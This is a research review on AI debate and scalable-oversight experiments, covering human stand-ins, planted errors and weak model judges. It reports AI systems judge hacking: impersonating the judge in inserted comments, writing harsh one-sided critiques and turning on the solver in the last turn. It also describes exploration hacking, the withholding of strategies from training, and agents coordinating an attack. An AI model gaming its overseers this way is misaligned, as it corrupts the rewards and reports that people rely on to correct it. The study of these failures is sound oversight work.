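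Deceiving the players wouldn't solve this problem, and it has its own drawbacks. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* reviews the concern that participants who suspect deception try to guess what the experimenter really wants and change their behaviour.

### Lies told with permission

A person who lies on an experimenter's instructions has little reason to feel guilty or to fear being found out. If signs of guilt and fear help judges detect lies, permitted lies should be harder to catch than lies told without permission.

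People are generally poor at catching lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. Average accuracy was above chance by about 0.40 of the standard deviation between judges (the effect size).

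Detection rates varied little from study to study, which gives no sign that permission to lie makes a large difference. This evidence is only indirect, because most laboratory lies are told on instruction and studies differ in many other ways. Oversight researchers could test the effect directly with a design from *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication* (Feeley and deTurck, 1998). In that study, 93 students had to explain how they had solved a set of anagrams. A confederate of the researchers had drawn some of them into looking at the answers. The experimenter asked some of these students to hide the cheating, while others hid it without permission. In a debate experiment, researchers could compare players who lie on instruction with players who lie to cover up something they have done.

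If permission to lie removes some signs of lying, it may make a human player a better stand-in for an AI system. Irving and Askell wanted debates without "tells", because an AI system wouldn't blush or hesitate. Written debates already hide the player's face and voice. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so in a spoken debate a large bonus could make an honest player look like a liar.

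Detecting a lie may depend more on what the judge asks than on how nervous the liar is. The National Communication Association describes an experiment in which interviewers asked people whether anyone had cheated while the researcher was out of the room. When the follow-up question was "Why should I believe you?", judges were right half the time or less. When the interviewer asked what the person's partner was going to say, accuracy rose to 70 per cent. That question worked because cheats had to guess an answer that honest people knew, so it could also work on a liar who feels no guilt.

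A more serious limitation is that an assigned liar doesn't choose when to lie. Imagine ten questions on which a judge would catch a lie 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent of the time. If the experimenters assign a player to lie on all ten, the judge catches half the lies on average. If a system can identify the two safest questions and lies only on those, the judge catches 10 per cent. Experimenters can bring human players closer to this selective lying by letting them decide which questions to lie on and paying them only for lies that succeed.

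### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

Experimenters usually call the debater with the wrong answer dishonest. But a debater who believes that answer isn't lying, and can argue for it as sincerely as the opponent argues for the truth. Debate is supposed to work because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and this doesn't protect against sincere mistakes.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether prior beliefs affect how well language models argue. They used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as each model's belief. They then dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145.

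The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and argued both sides in separate debates. All four models were more persuasive when the side they argued for matched the belief the researchers had measured. The same was true in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own preferences could also explain it. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question in 84.5 per cent of its decisions, whoever was arguing for it. Suppose a judge picks its favoured side 85 per cent of the time regardless of the arguments, and shares a debater's belief on 80 per cent of questions. The debater will win 71 per cent of the time when arguing for its belief and 29 per cent when arguing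 against it, even if belief has no effect on how well it argues.

Another test makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers gave a different model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far this comparison holds. GPT-5-chat's own preferences may also have affected its ratings.

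The results give experimenters a reason to ask human and AI debaters what they believe before assigning sides, though they don't show that a model told to defend a false answer argues less well than it could. If wrong answers win mainly when the debater believes them, the protocol has trouble with shared or sincere mistakes, but if they win as often when the debater knows they are wrong, it has trouble with lies. Experimenters can't distinguish these two problems if they record only the assigned side.

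In a standard debate, the experimenter assigns the sides, which also hides whether a debater would choose to tell the judge what they want to hear. Before some sessions, the researchers let a model pick its side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

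Speaking order can also distort results. When models debated in turns, so that the second could answer the first in every round, the second debater won far more often than expected by chance in five of the six pairings. Human debates in which one side always speaks last could have the same bias.

### The judge who expects a lie

In consultancy, the player usually defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knows this. A developer who uses an AI system for real work might receive one deliberate lie in a hundred answers, or none. The same judge can therefore perform much better in the experiment than at work.

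Take a judge who flags 80 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of honest answers. If half of 10,000 answers are lies, the judge flags 4,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, so 80 per cent of the flags are right. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, there are 100 lies and 9,900 honest answers. The judge flags 80 of the lies and 1,980 of the honest answers, so only about 4 per cent of the flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

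*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of answers that are lies, *h* is the share of lies the judge flags and *f* is the share of honest answers the judge flags. The table also shows the result for the average judge in the research that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, who flagged 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths.

| Share of answers that are lies | Flags that are right, judge in the example (%) | Flags that are right, average judge of lies (%) |
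|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80 | 55 |
| 1 in 10 | 31 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a flag from the average judge raises the chance that an answer is a lie only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. When 1 per cent of answers are lies, the judge in the example would have to cut false alarms from 20 per cent of honest answers to about 0.8 per cent for half of the flags to be right.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on how much work each flag creates. A developer may accept 25 false alarms for every lie the judge catches if each flag only triggers a quick second check. But if each one takes a specialist a day, people will soon start to ignore the flags.

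The calculation assumes that the judge behaves the same way in both settings, which is unlikely. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard those they interact with as honest. A warning counteracts that tendency, but months of honest answers would probably restore it. Suppose the judge becomes more trusting and flags only 40 per cent of lies and 2 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, about 17 per cent of the flags are right, up from 4 per cent, but 60 per cent of the lies go undetected. An experiment with warned judges would have put that last figure at 20 per cent.

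Debate avoids much of this problem. The rules require the two debaters to defend different answers, so if exactly one answer is right, one debater is defending a wrong one. This holds in real use as well as in the experiment. The judge compares two cases and doesn't need to decide how suspicious to be of a single speaker. Alex in the chess experiment had a similar advantage because he knew that two of his three advisers wanted him to lose.

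For protocols with a single speaker, experimenters could vary the share of lies between groups of judges and see how the judges' behaviour changes. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the model was usually right, so their situation was closer to normal use than that of judges who expect a lie half the time. Rare lies make such experiments expensive, though, because if one answer in a hundred is a lie, a judge has to read 5,000 answers to see 50 lies.

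### Errors that people plant

People can also stand in for an AI system by writing mistakes it might make. Someone inserts a flaw into a piece of work and records where it is. This gives the experimenters an answer key, even when nobody could be sure of finding every natural error in the work.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques pointing out flaws in summaries, and tested whether the critiques helped people notice those flaws. Models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including some that were deliberately misleading. The critiques helped people find both the deliberate flaws and the ordinary mistakes made by people and models.

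Help that worked on planted flaws therefore also worked on natural ones in that task, but this might not last. The study also found that larger models generally wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to point out, although on most tasks they also became good enough at criticism to make up for this. Flaws planted by people don't become subtler as the model improves, so a test built from them could stay equally easy while the model's own mistakes became harder to find.

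In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They used the bugs and descriptions to train a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

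This is good evidence that practice on planted bugs can teach a model to find natural ones. It is harder to tell whether planted or natural bugs are easier to catch, because a fair comparison needs a complete list of the natural bugs, and researchers can list only those that somebody has already noticed. Suppose some code has 100 natural bugs, and earlier reviewers found 60 of them. A critic that finds 54 of those 60 appears to catch 90 per cent, but if it finds only ten of the other 40, its true rate is 64 per cent.

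Planted and natural errors also differ in how they arise. A contractor usually plants an error by changing one part of working code, so the rest still shows what the code was meant to do. A model that has misunderstood the task may write code that is wrong throughout but internally consistent. A reviewer who looks for the part that doesn't fit could find the planted error and miss the natural one.

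A planted error is closer to sabotage because the contractor knows where the flaw is and tries to hide it, as a deceptive AI system would. The main limitation is then the contractor's skill. Researchers can instead ask a model to plant the flaws, as Engels and colleagues did in their code game, but a model following instructions still has an assigned motive.

The difference between planted and natural errors matters most when people use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose experimenters plant 50 errors in some code, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 natural errors. If reviewers are equally likely to find both kinds, they have caught about 80 per cent of the natural errors too, so the code had about 25 and five remain. If they are only half as likely to find a natural error, the code had about 50 and 30 remain.

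## Training pressure, copies and shared errors

A contractor who plants a bug in some code tries a few ideas and keeps the one that looks hardest to spot, while training tries thousands of answers and reinforces whichever ones the judge rewards, even if nobody intended a trick. Two AI debaters may also be copies of one model, with the same blind spots, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. A few people can't reproduce these conditions, so most of the evidence has to come from training real models.

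### How search makes rare tricks common

Take again the case in which one dishonest argument in 1,000 fools the judge. If a debater tries *n* such arguments at random, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is 2 per cent with 20 tries, 14 per cent with 154 tries (the number of debates Michael and colleagues' students held), and 99.995 per cent with 10,000 tries.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained language models by having them debate maths problems. Each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so 20 steps gave the models more than 10,000 tries at debating for about $50.

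Training also makes a model repeat what worked. Suppose the rare argument always wins, other dishonest arguments win half the time, and each round of training scales how often the model uses each argument by its win rate. The odds that the model uses the rare argument then double every round, from about 1 to 1,000 at the start to roughly even after ten rounds and about 1,000 to 1 after 20.

A dishonest debater can learn from a judge's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. It can learn nothing from a judge who picks the wrong side in a random tenth of debates, but it can learn to use a kind of argument that the judge always falls for. A model that does this is *judge hacking*, which means winning approval by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes rather than by being right.

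The calculation understates what people can find, because they don't search at random. Someone who understands the judge may think of a trick on the first attempt that would take random search thousands of tries. OpenAI's small team of human debaters found obfuscated arguments this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debates may tend towards such arguments in some settings. Training could therefore plausibly find a trick that a few people found.

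### Answers that the judge accepts

A small experiment shows that judge hacking requires little cunning. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models to solve arithmetic word problems. A judge model read each problem and solution without seeing the right answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured accepting the solution. The judge stayed the same throughout training.

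Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge. The table shows results for four of them, all with the smaller model, on problems not used in training.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, before and after 150 steps (%) | Answers that were right, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
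| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations. When Wang rewarded right answers instead of using a judge, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judge had prevented that model from improving. The smaller model didn't improve detectably even when rewarded for right answers, so only its steep falls in accuracy are evidence against the judges.

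After about 19 steps, or some 1,200 answers, the one-billion-parameter judge was accepting half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. The largest judge in the table took an estimated 192 steps to reach the same point. More accurate judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different developers varied widely.

One of the wrong answers that the largest judge accepted was to a problem about three children's drawings. The model correctly worked out that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A person told to fool the judge would probably have invented a cleverer error, but training only had to favour solutions whose errors the judge missed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same kind of failure when a model trains on its own verdicts.

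The problem also appears in more capable models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model trained without an opponent, its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments inserted into its solutions. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

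A human player would be unlikely to show this failure in front of a human judge, because the judge can tell their own notes from the player's text. But people also have recurring weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Wen and others, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

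*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found systematic errors in people who judged debates about short mystery stories. The 245 judges who explained their decisions reasoned in different ways, some from physical evidence and others from who had the opportunity. Some kinds of reasoning went with better verdicts, but none protected judges from the biases under study. A human debater has to guess which bias to exploit, but a model trained on thousands of verdicts can learn this from its rewards.

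Theorists have started to treat this as a separate problem from obfuscated arguments. In their 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues' study of human and AI judges. They suggest that juries of different kinds of judge may reduce the risk. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also identifies systematic human error as a weakness of debate and explores ways to strengthen the protocol against it.

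### Training the critic as well

If one model learns to exploit the judge, an opponent might learn to expose this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early test, using the hidden-story questions from QuALITY. It had a model debate copies of itself and trained it to give the kind of speeches that a judge model preferred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the gain in judge accuracy at a modest 4 per cent, approximately. The 2024 experiment assigned the debaters their answers, so it couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

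Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. They trained one model in two roles, a solver who answers the problem and a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the solver, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. They used the right answers only to measure the results.

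At its best, the model trained without an opponent solved 72.6 per cent of new problems. The model trained with debate solved 74.7 per cent, and one trained on the right answers solved 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That figure is uncertain because it compares three runs without an opponent, four with debate and only one with right answers. The more useful result is that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

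The result depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, a problem in OpenAI's human debates.

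Training can also override the instructions that define a player's role. In most runs, the critic was told to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, so by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. A solver instructed to give wrong answers likewise learned to solve the problems instead. A person told to play an honest critic usually does so for the length of the study, but the same instructions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves after training.

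Wells and colleagues found more judge hacking. They also used a solver and a critic on maths problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, where the critic spoke last, the weaker judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and then denounce the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

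Aphyer had planned a similar betrayal in the chess experiment, but the model learned its version from rewards alone and then used it systematically.

The solver's answers still kept improving, and were better than those from training without a critic. This can happen because the training compared several attempts at each problem. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Training stops encouraging accuracy only when that difference disappears. These results come from a single run of each method, and Wells and colleagues say they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison method.

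They blame the critic's one-sided reward and the fact that it spoke last. Those can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both and the judge remained reliable. The stricter word limits in that experiment probably helped, and the judges, models and problems also differed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, critics began to invent quotations, and letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable. But the reply gave the judge more material and also meant the critic no longer spoke last, so it isn't clear which change helped.

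Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training with less computation by generating several answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Improving both the solver and the critic this way worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the solver against a fixed critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, by contrast, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training with no critic.

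The methods may explain the difference. Picking the best of several answers can only find behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that it almost never showed at first. Khan and colleagues' debaters chose from 16 drafts, and a trick that appears in one draft in 1,000 would turn up in a random set of 16 only 1.6 per cent of the time.

It isn't clear that debate helps in training by exposing flaws. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* varied how hard players searched for moves that would win over a fixed judge. As players searched harder, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy but stayed flat in debate. However, debate did barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent may mainly have made the judge harder to exploit.

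If so, experiments with human players can also underestimate the value of debate. They measure whether an opponent helps the judge on a fixed set of questions, with players who don't change much. A protocol that doesn't improve accuracy in such a test could still be valuable if it kept accuracy from collapsing over thousands of training steps.

### Two debaters with the same blind spots

Two AI debaters are often the same model with different instructions, whereas two physicists in a debate have usually had different teachers and made different mistakes. A copy is a good opponent for a debater that deliberately hides a flaw in its argument, because the copy can probably detect the flaw too. It is a worse safeguard when the first debater misses the flaw, because the copy may miss it as well.

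Suppose each debater overlooks a certain kind of flaw 20 per cent of the time. If the first debater has overlooked it, the chance that the second will too is

*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is 0.2 and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one debater's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always err together.

| Correlation between the debaters' errors | Chance that the second overlooks what the first overlooked (%) |
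|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 96 |

The correlation between two people won't be exactly zero. They may have learned from the same textbook, and all three of Alex's advisers in the chess experiment liked a queen move that could have got the queen trapped. But the correlation between copies of a model can be very high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured it in single-model juries and, on one test, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. These juries voted on answers, so the figures only suggest how debaters might behave.

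Giving a model a different role may reduce the overlap in errors. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model served as solver and critic, and the critic still found skipped steps and miscopied numbers in the solver's work. A model that misses a slip while writing a solution may notice it when looking for faults, as people often do. Misconceptions that affect the model in both roles would be harder to catch.

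Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Mixed juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* did worse than they would have if their members had erred independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 questions on which a specialised judge model was confidently wrong. On 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. In some of these cases the answer key may be wrong, and good judges would agree there too, so the figure probably overstates how often the models make the same errors.

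Shared errors limit how much a jury can improve on a single judge. If seven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 71 per cent of the time when they err independently, but only 60 per cent when they always err together. Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from three to seven didn't significantly improve its verdicts. Discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent when the panel mixed several models, but not when all seven were copies. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

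The judge may also share blind spots with the debaters. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* conjectured that a critic from the same model family as the judge could miss the same errors. Kenton and colleagues list the similarity between their judge and debaters as one way their experiment differs from people overseeing a superhuman system.

Human players can partly imitate copies of a model. When Barnes argued both sides of the question about two pipes, the liar and the honest debater had the same knowledge and gaps. Experimenters could repeat this with many people, then compare how many flaws go unnoticed when one person plays both sides and when two people do. This would measure how many more flaws people miss when they share blind spots, but it wouldn't reveal which blind spots a particular model has.

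### Knowledge without words, and crowds of agents

An expert who stands in for an AI system knows things the judge doesn't, but other people know them too and have words for them. A layperson could follow the expert's argument after a few years of study. An AI system, however, might rely on patterns that nobody has named. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that solutions for aligning a superhuman system may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, which would leave them unable to identify the errors.

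Training experiments have begun to measure a milder form of this problem. Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train a critic on two tasks. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, but it learned much more slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. So it seems easier for a model to recognise the truth than to get a weaker judge to accept it. However, the judge may have been inconsistent or hard to persuade, so the result doesn't show that the critic had knowledge it couldn't express.

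Experimenters could create a similar gap with people by giving a chess player the best move from a chess program but no reasons for it. The player would then have to persuade a novice judge that the move is right without knowing why. This would test how judges treat a claim that nobody present can explain, but not what happens when an AI system offers reasons that only it can follow.

The errors may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for hidden scheming in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer who looks for human mistakes may not check for it. People who plant errors for an experiment also tend to choose mistakes that humans make.

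Another problem is that many copies of an agent may all cause harm at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of doing something harmful in a given situation. If they act independently, about ten will do it, and there will almost never be more than 30. If they are copies that all react the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but an overseer who prepared for ten could not cope with 1,000.

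Agents can also influence one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and joined in an attack on another company. An experiment with two debaters and a judge is too small to show behaviour spreading through a large group. Researchers could recruit hundreds of people, but they would differ in background and temperament far more than copies of one model do.

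### What the debate safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the agent answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each job. The setting is meant to be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad answers can't do great harm.

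The argument rests on four claims. The last two columns set out what experiments with people could add and what else the claim needs.

| Claim | What human players and judges can add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent so good at debate that neither side could do much better with another strategy | Examples of strategies that training should have found | Evidence that training explored well enough |
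| An agent this good at debate gives wrong answers at most a small, known fraction of the time | Measurements of judges' errors, and examples of obfuscated arguments | Theory, and tests with trained debaters |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because training continues | Very little | Measurements during use |
| Errors at that rate can't lead to unacceptable harm | Very little | Analysis of the agent's access and of the harm it could do |

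For the first claim, the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use a good objection that it doesn't want people to learn about. A human player can also hold back, but isn't retrained after each debate and so has no comparable pressure to resist.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee good exploration. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, the other debater has found no powerful strategy that it had previously missed. They also expect that researchers will need new methods for examining a model's internals.

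Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check, pairing solvers and critics saved at nearby points in training. Both seemed to stop improving well before the end, which suggests that training had stabilized. But the check compares only strategies the model tried, so it can't rule out a better one.

Better exploration also makes the second claim harder to support. A model that has tried every strategy likely to earn a high reward has also tried the ones that exploit the judge. The safety case assumes that human judges, or models that imitate them, reliably reward correct answers on the questions they face, and training determines which questions those are. A judge who is right 95 per cent of the time on disputes between students may do much worse on disputes that remain after 10,000 rounds of selection in training.

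Researchers could measure this drop directly by showing human judges debates from the beginning, middle and end of a training run, without telling them which is which. If the human judges were less accurate on the later debates, the debaters would have learned tactics that mislead people as well as the model judge. If only the model judge did worse, the developers would have found a flaw in how it imitates human judgement. Researchers would learn more about the second claim from either result than from another set of debates between human players.

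## Weaker models in place of human overseers

Having human judges evaluate the debates from a training run would take weeks. Researchers have to recruit people and try out the instructions, and each judgement can take tens of minutes. If the rules are faulty, they have to start again. Many researchers therefore use a real AI system but replace the human judge with a weaker model, which lets them test a new protocol in a few hours.

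Most of the training experiments described so far used weaker models as judges. Their results apply to people only if the judge model makes mistakes in roughly the same cases as a person would.

### A weak model as novice or teacher

*Artificial sandwiching* replaces the human novices in a sandwiching experiment with a second model that researchers have weakened or restricted so that it can't do the task alone. For example, a small model might judge a debate about exam questions between two larger models, or a model that can read only short passages might question one that has read a whole document.

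Using a weaker model in place of the human overseer gives researchers more tasks to choose from, because they can use any task the model fails at, even one that most people find easy. But the model still has to be capable enough to fill the human's role, and researchers get no practice working with real people.

Two versions of one model may differ only in ability. If the stronger one is honest, the weaker one does best by accepting all its answers, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers therefore have to create a conflict between them, as debate does by having one player defend a wrong answer.

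One proposal for testing other protocols uses chess. A weak program takes advice from a strong one, but some of the advice secretly comes from a program trained to lose in ways a weak player wouldn't notice. Researchers can vary how often this happens and see when the advice stops being useful. However, the setup may only test how well a program learns from unreliable advice, which isn't a problem specific to AI systems with aims of their own.

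Choosing between two answers also leaves out much of what a human supervisor does. Someone who wants a good essay has to convey what they consider good. Experimenters could imitate this by giving the weak model a hidden goal and testing whether the strong model ends up pursuing it.

Researchers can also train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, an approach called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Burns and others as showing that this kind of supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

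How well this works depends on whether the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern. As in judge hacking, the strong model can learn a mistake only if it does, such as approving every long answer. If 30 per cent of the weak model's answers are wrong at random, the strong model does best by learning the rule behind the other 70 per cent.

Two differences could make such experiments too optimistic about human supervisors. A large model is trained on human writing, so it may predict and copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Its training data also includes many correct answers by people more expert than its weak teacher, whereas a superhuman model would have no text by superhuman authors to learn from.

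### Nine tasks with model judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test of model judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set combined text with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

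Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models on the text questions. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A stricter test is whether a judge does better after a debate than when answering alone.

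| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters about as strong as itself. The two judges in between were the best stand-ins for a person supervising a stronger system, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

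The judges' training may explain part of this. Developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. Telling the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or made them worse. People are used to hearing two sides of an argument, so a protocol that fails with a model judge might still help them.

The team also tested what happens when the AI picks its own side, as it would in real use. On the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judges, Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time. In open consultancy, where it faced no opponent, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

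Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a consultant is right 84 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. The judge is then correct 77 per cent of the time. Suppose that, with an opponent present, the judge accepts 82 per cent of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. The judge is still correct 77 per cent of the time, but rejects five times as many wrong answers. The difference matters when developers use the verdicts as rewards.

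### When the judge checks and when it agrees

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way of producing these rewards. In their protocol, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge labels the answer right or wrong. Unlike most debaters, the critic doesn't have to attack an answer it agrees with.

Judges were scored on how well they identified both right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. For the three pairs of models that benefited, adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, or by 7 for one pair with simpler instructions. Judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

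In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often after seeing the critic's response, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these causes from general differences in ability. But the result suggests measuring how often human judges, too, check a critic's claim before relying on it.

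Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models cooperate instead of compete. They used 620 difficult questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. Over up to five turns, each model looked for the root of the disagreement, then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weak judge read the discussion and gave the final answer.

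Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after these discussions, 57.0 per cent after reading two independent explanations, 49.2 per cent after debates, and 19.6 per cent on their own.

We can learn little about the judge from these figures, because the two models agreed in at least 96 per cent of discussions and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, but a supervisor would have to know which model was better. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason reliably and follow instructions. If the two models agreed on a false answer, a judge who accepts every agreement would approve it, whether that judge was a model or a person.

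Sometimes the model judge is a candidate for the supervisor's job rather than a stand-in for a human. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues expect that developers could naturally use one generation of model to judge the next. If so, the model's own errors are what matter. Their finding that critics could win by writing at length is then direct evidence about a supervisor developers might use, but only weak evidence about how people would respond.

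### People and models judging the same debates

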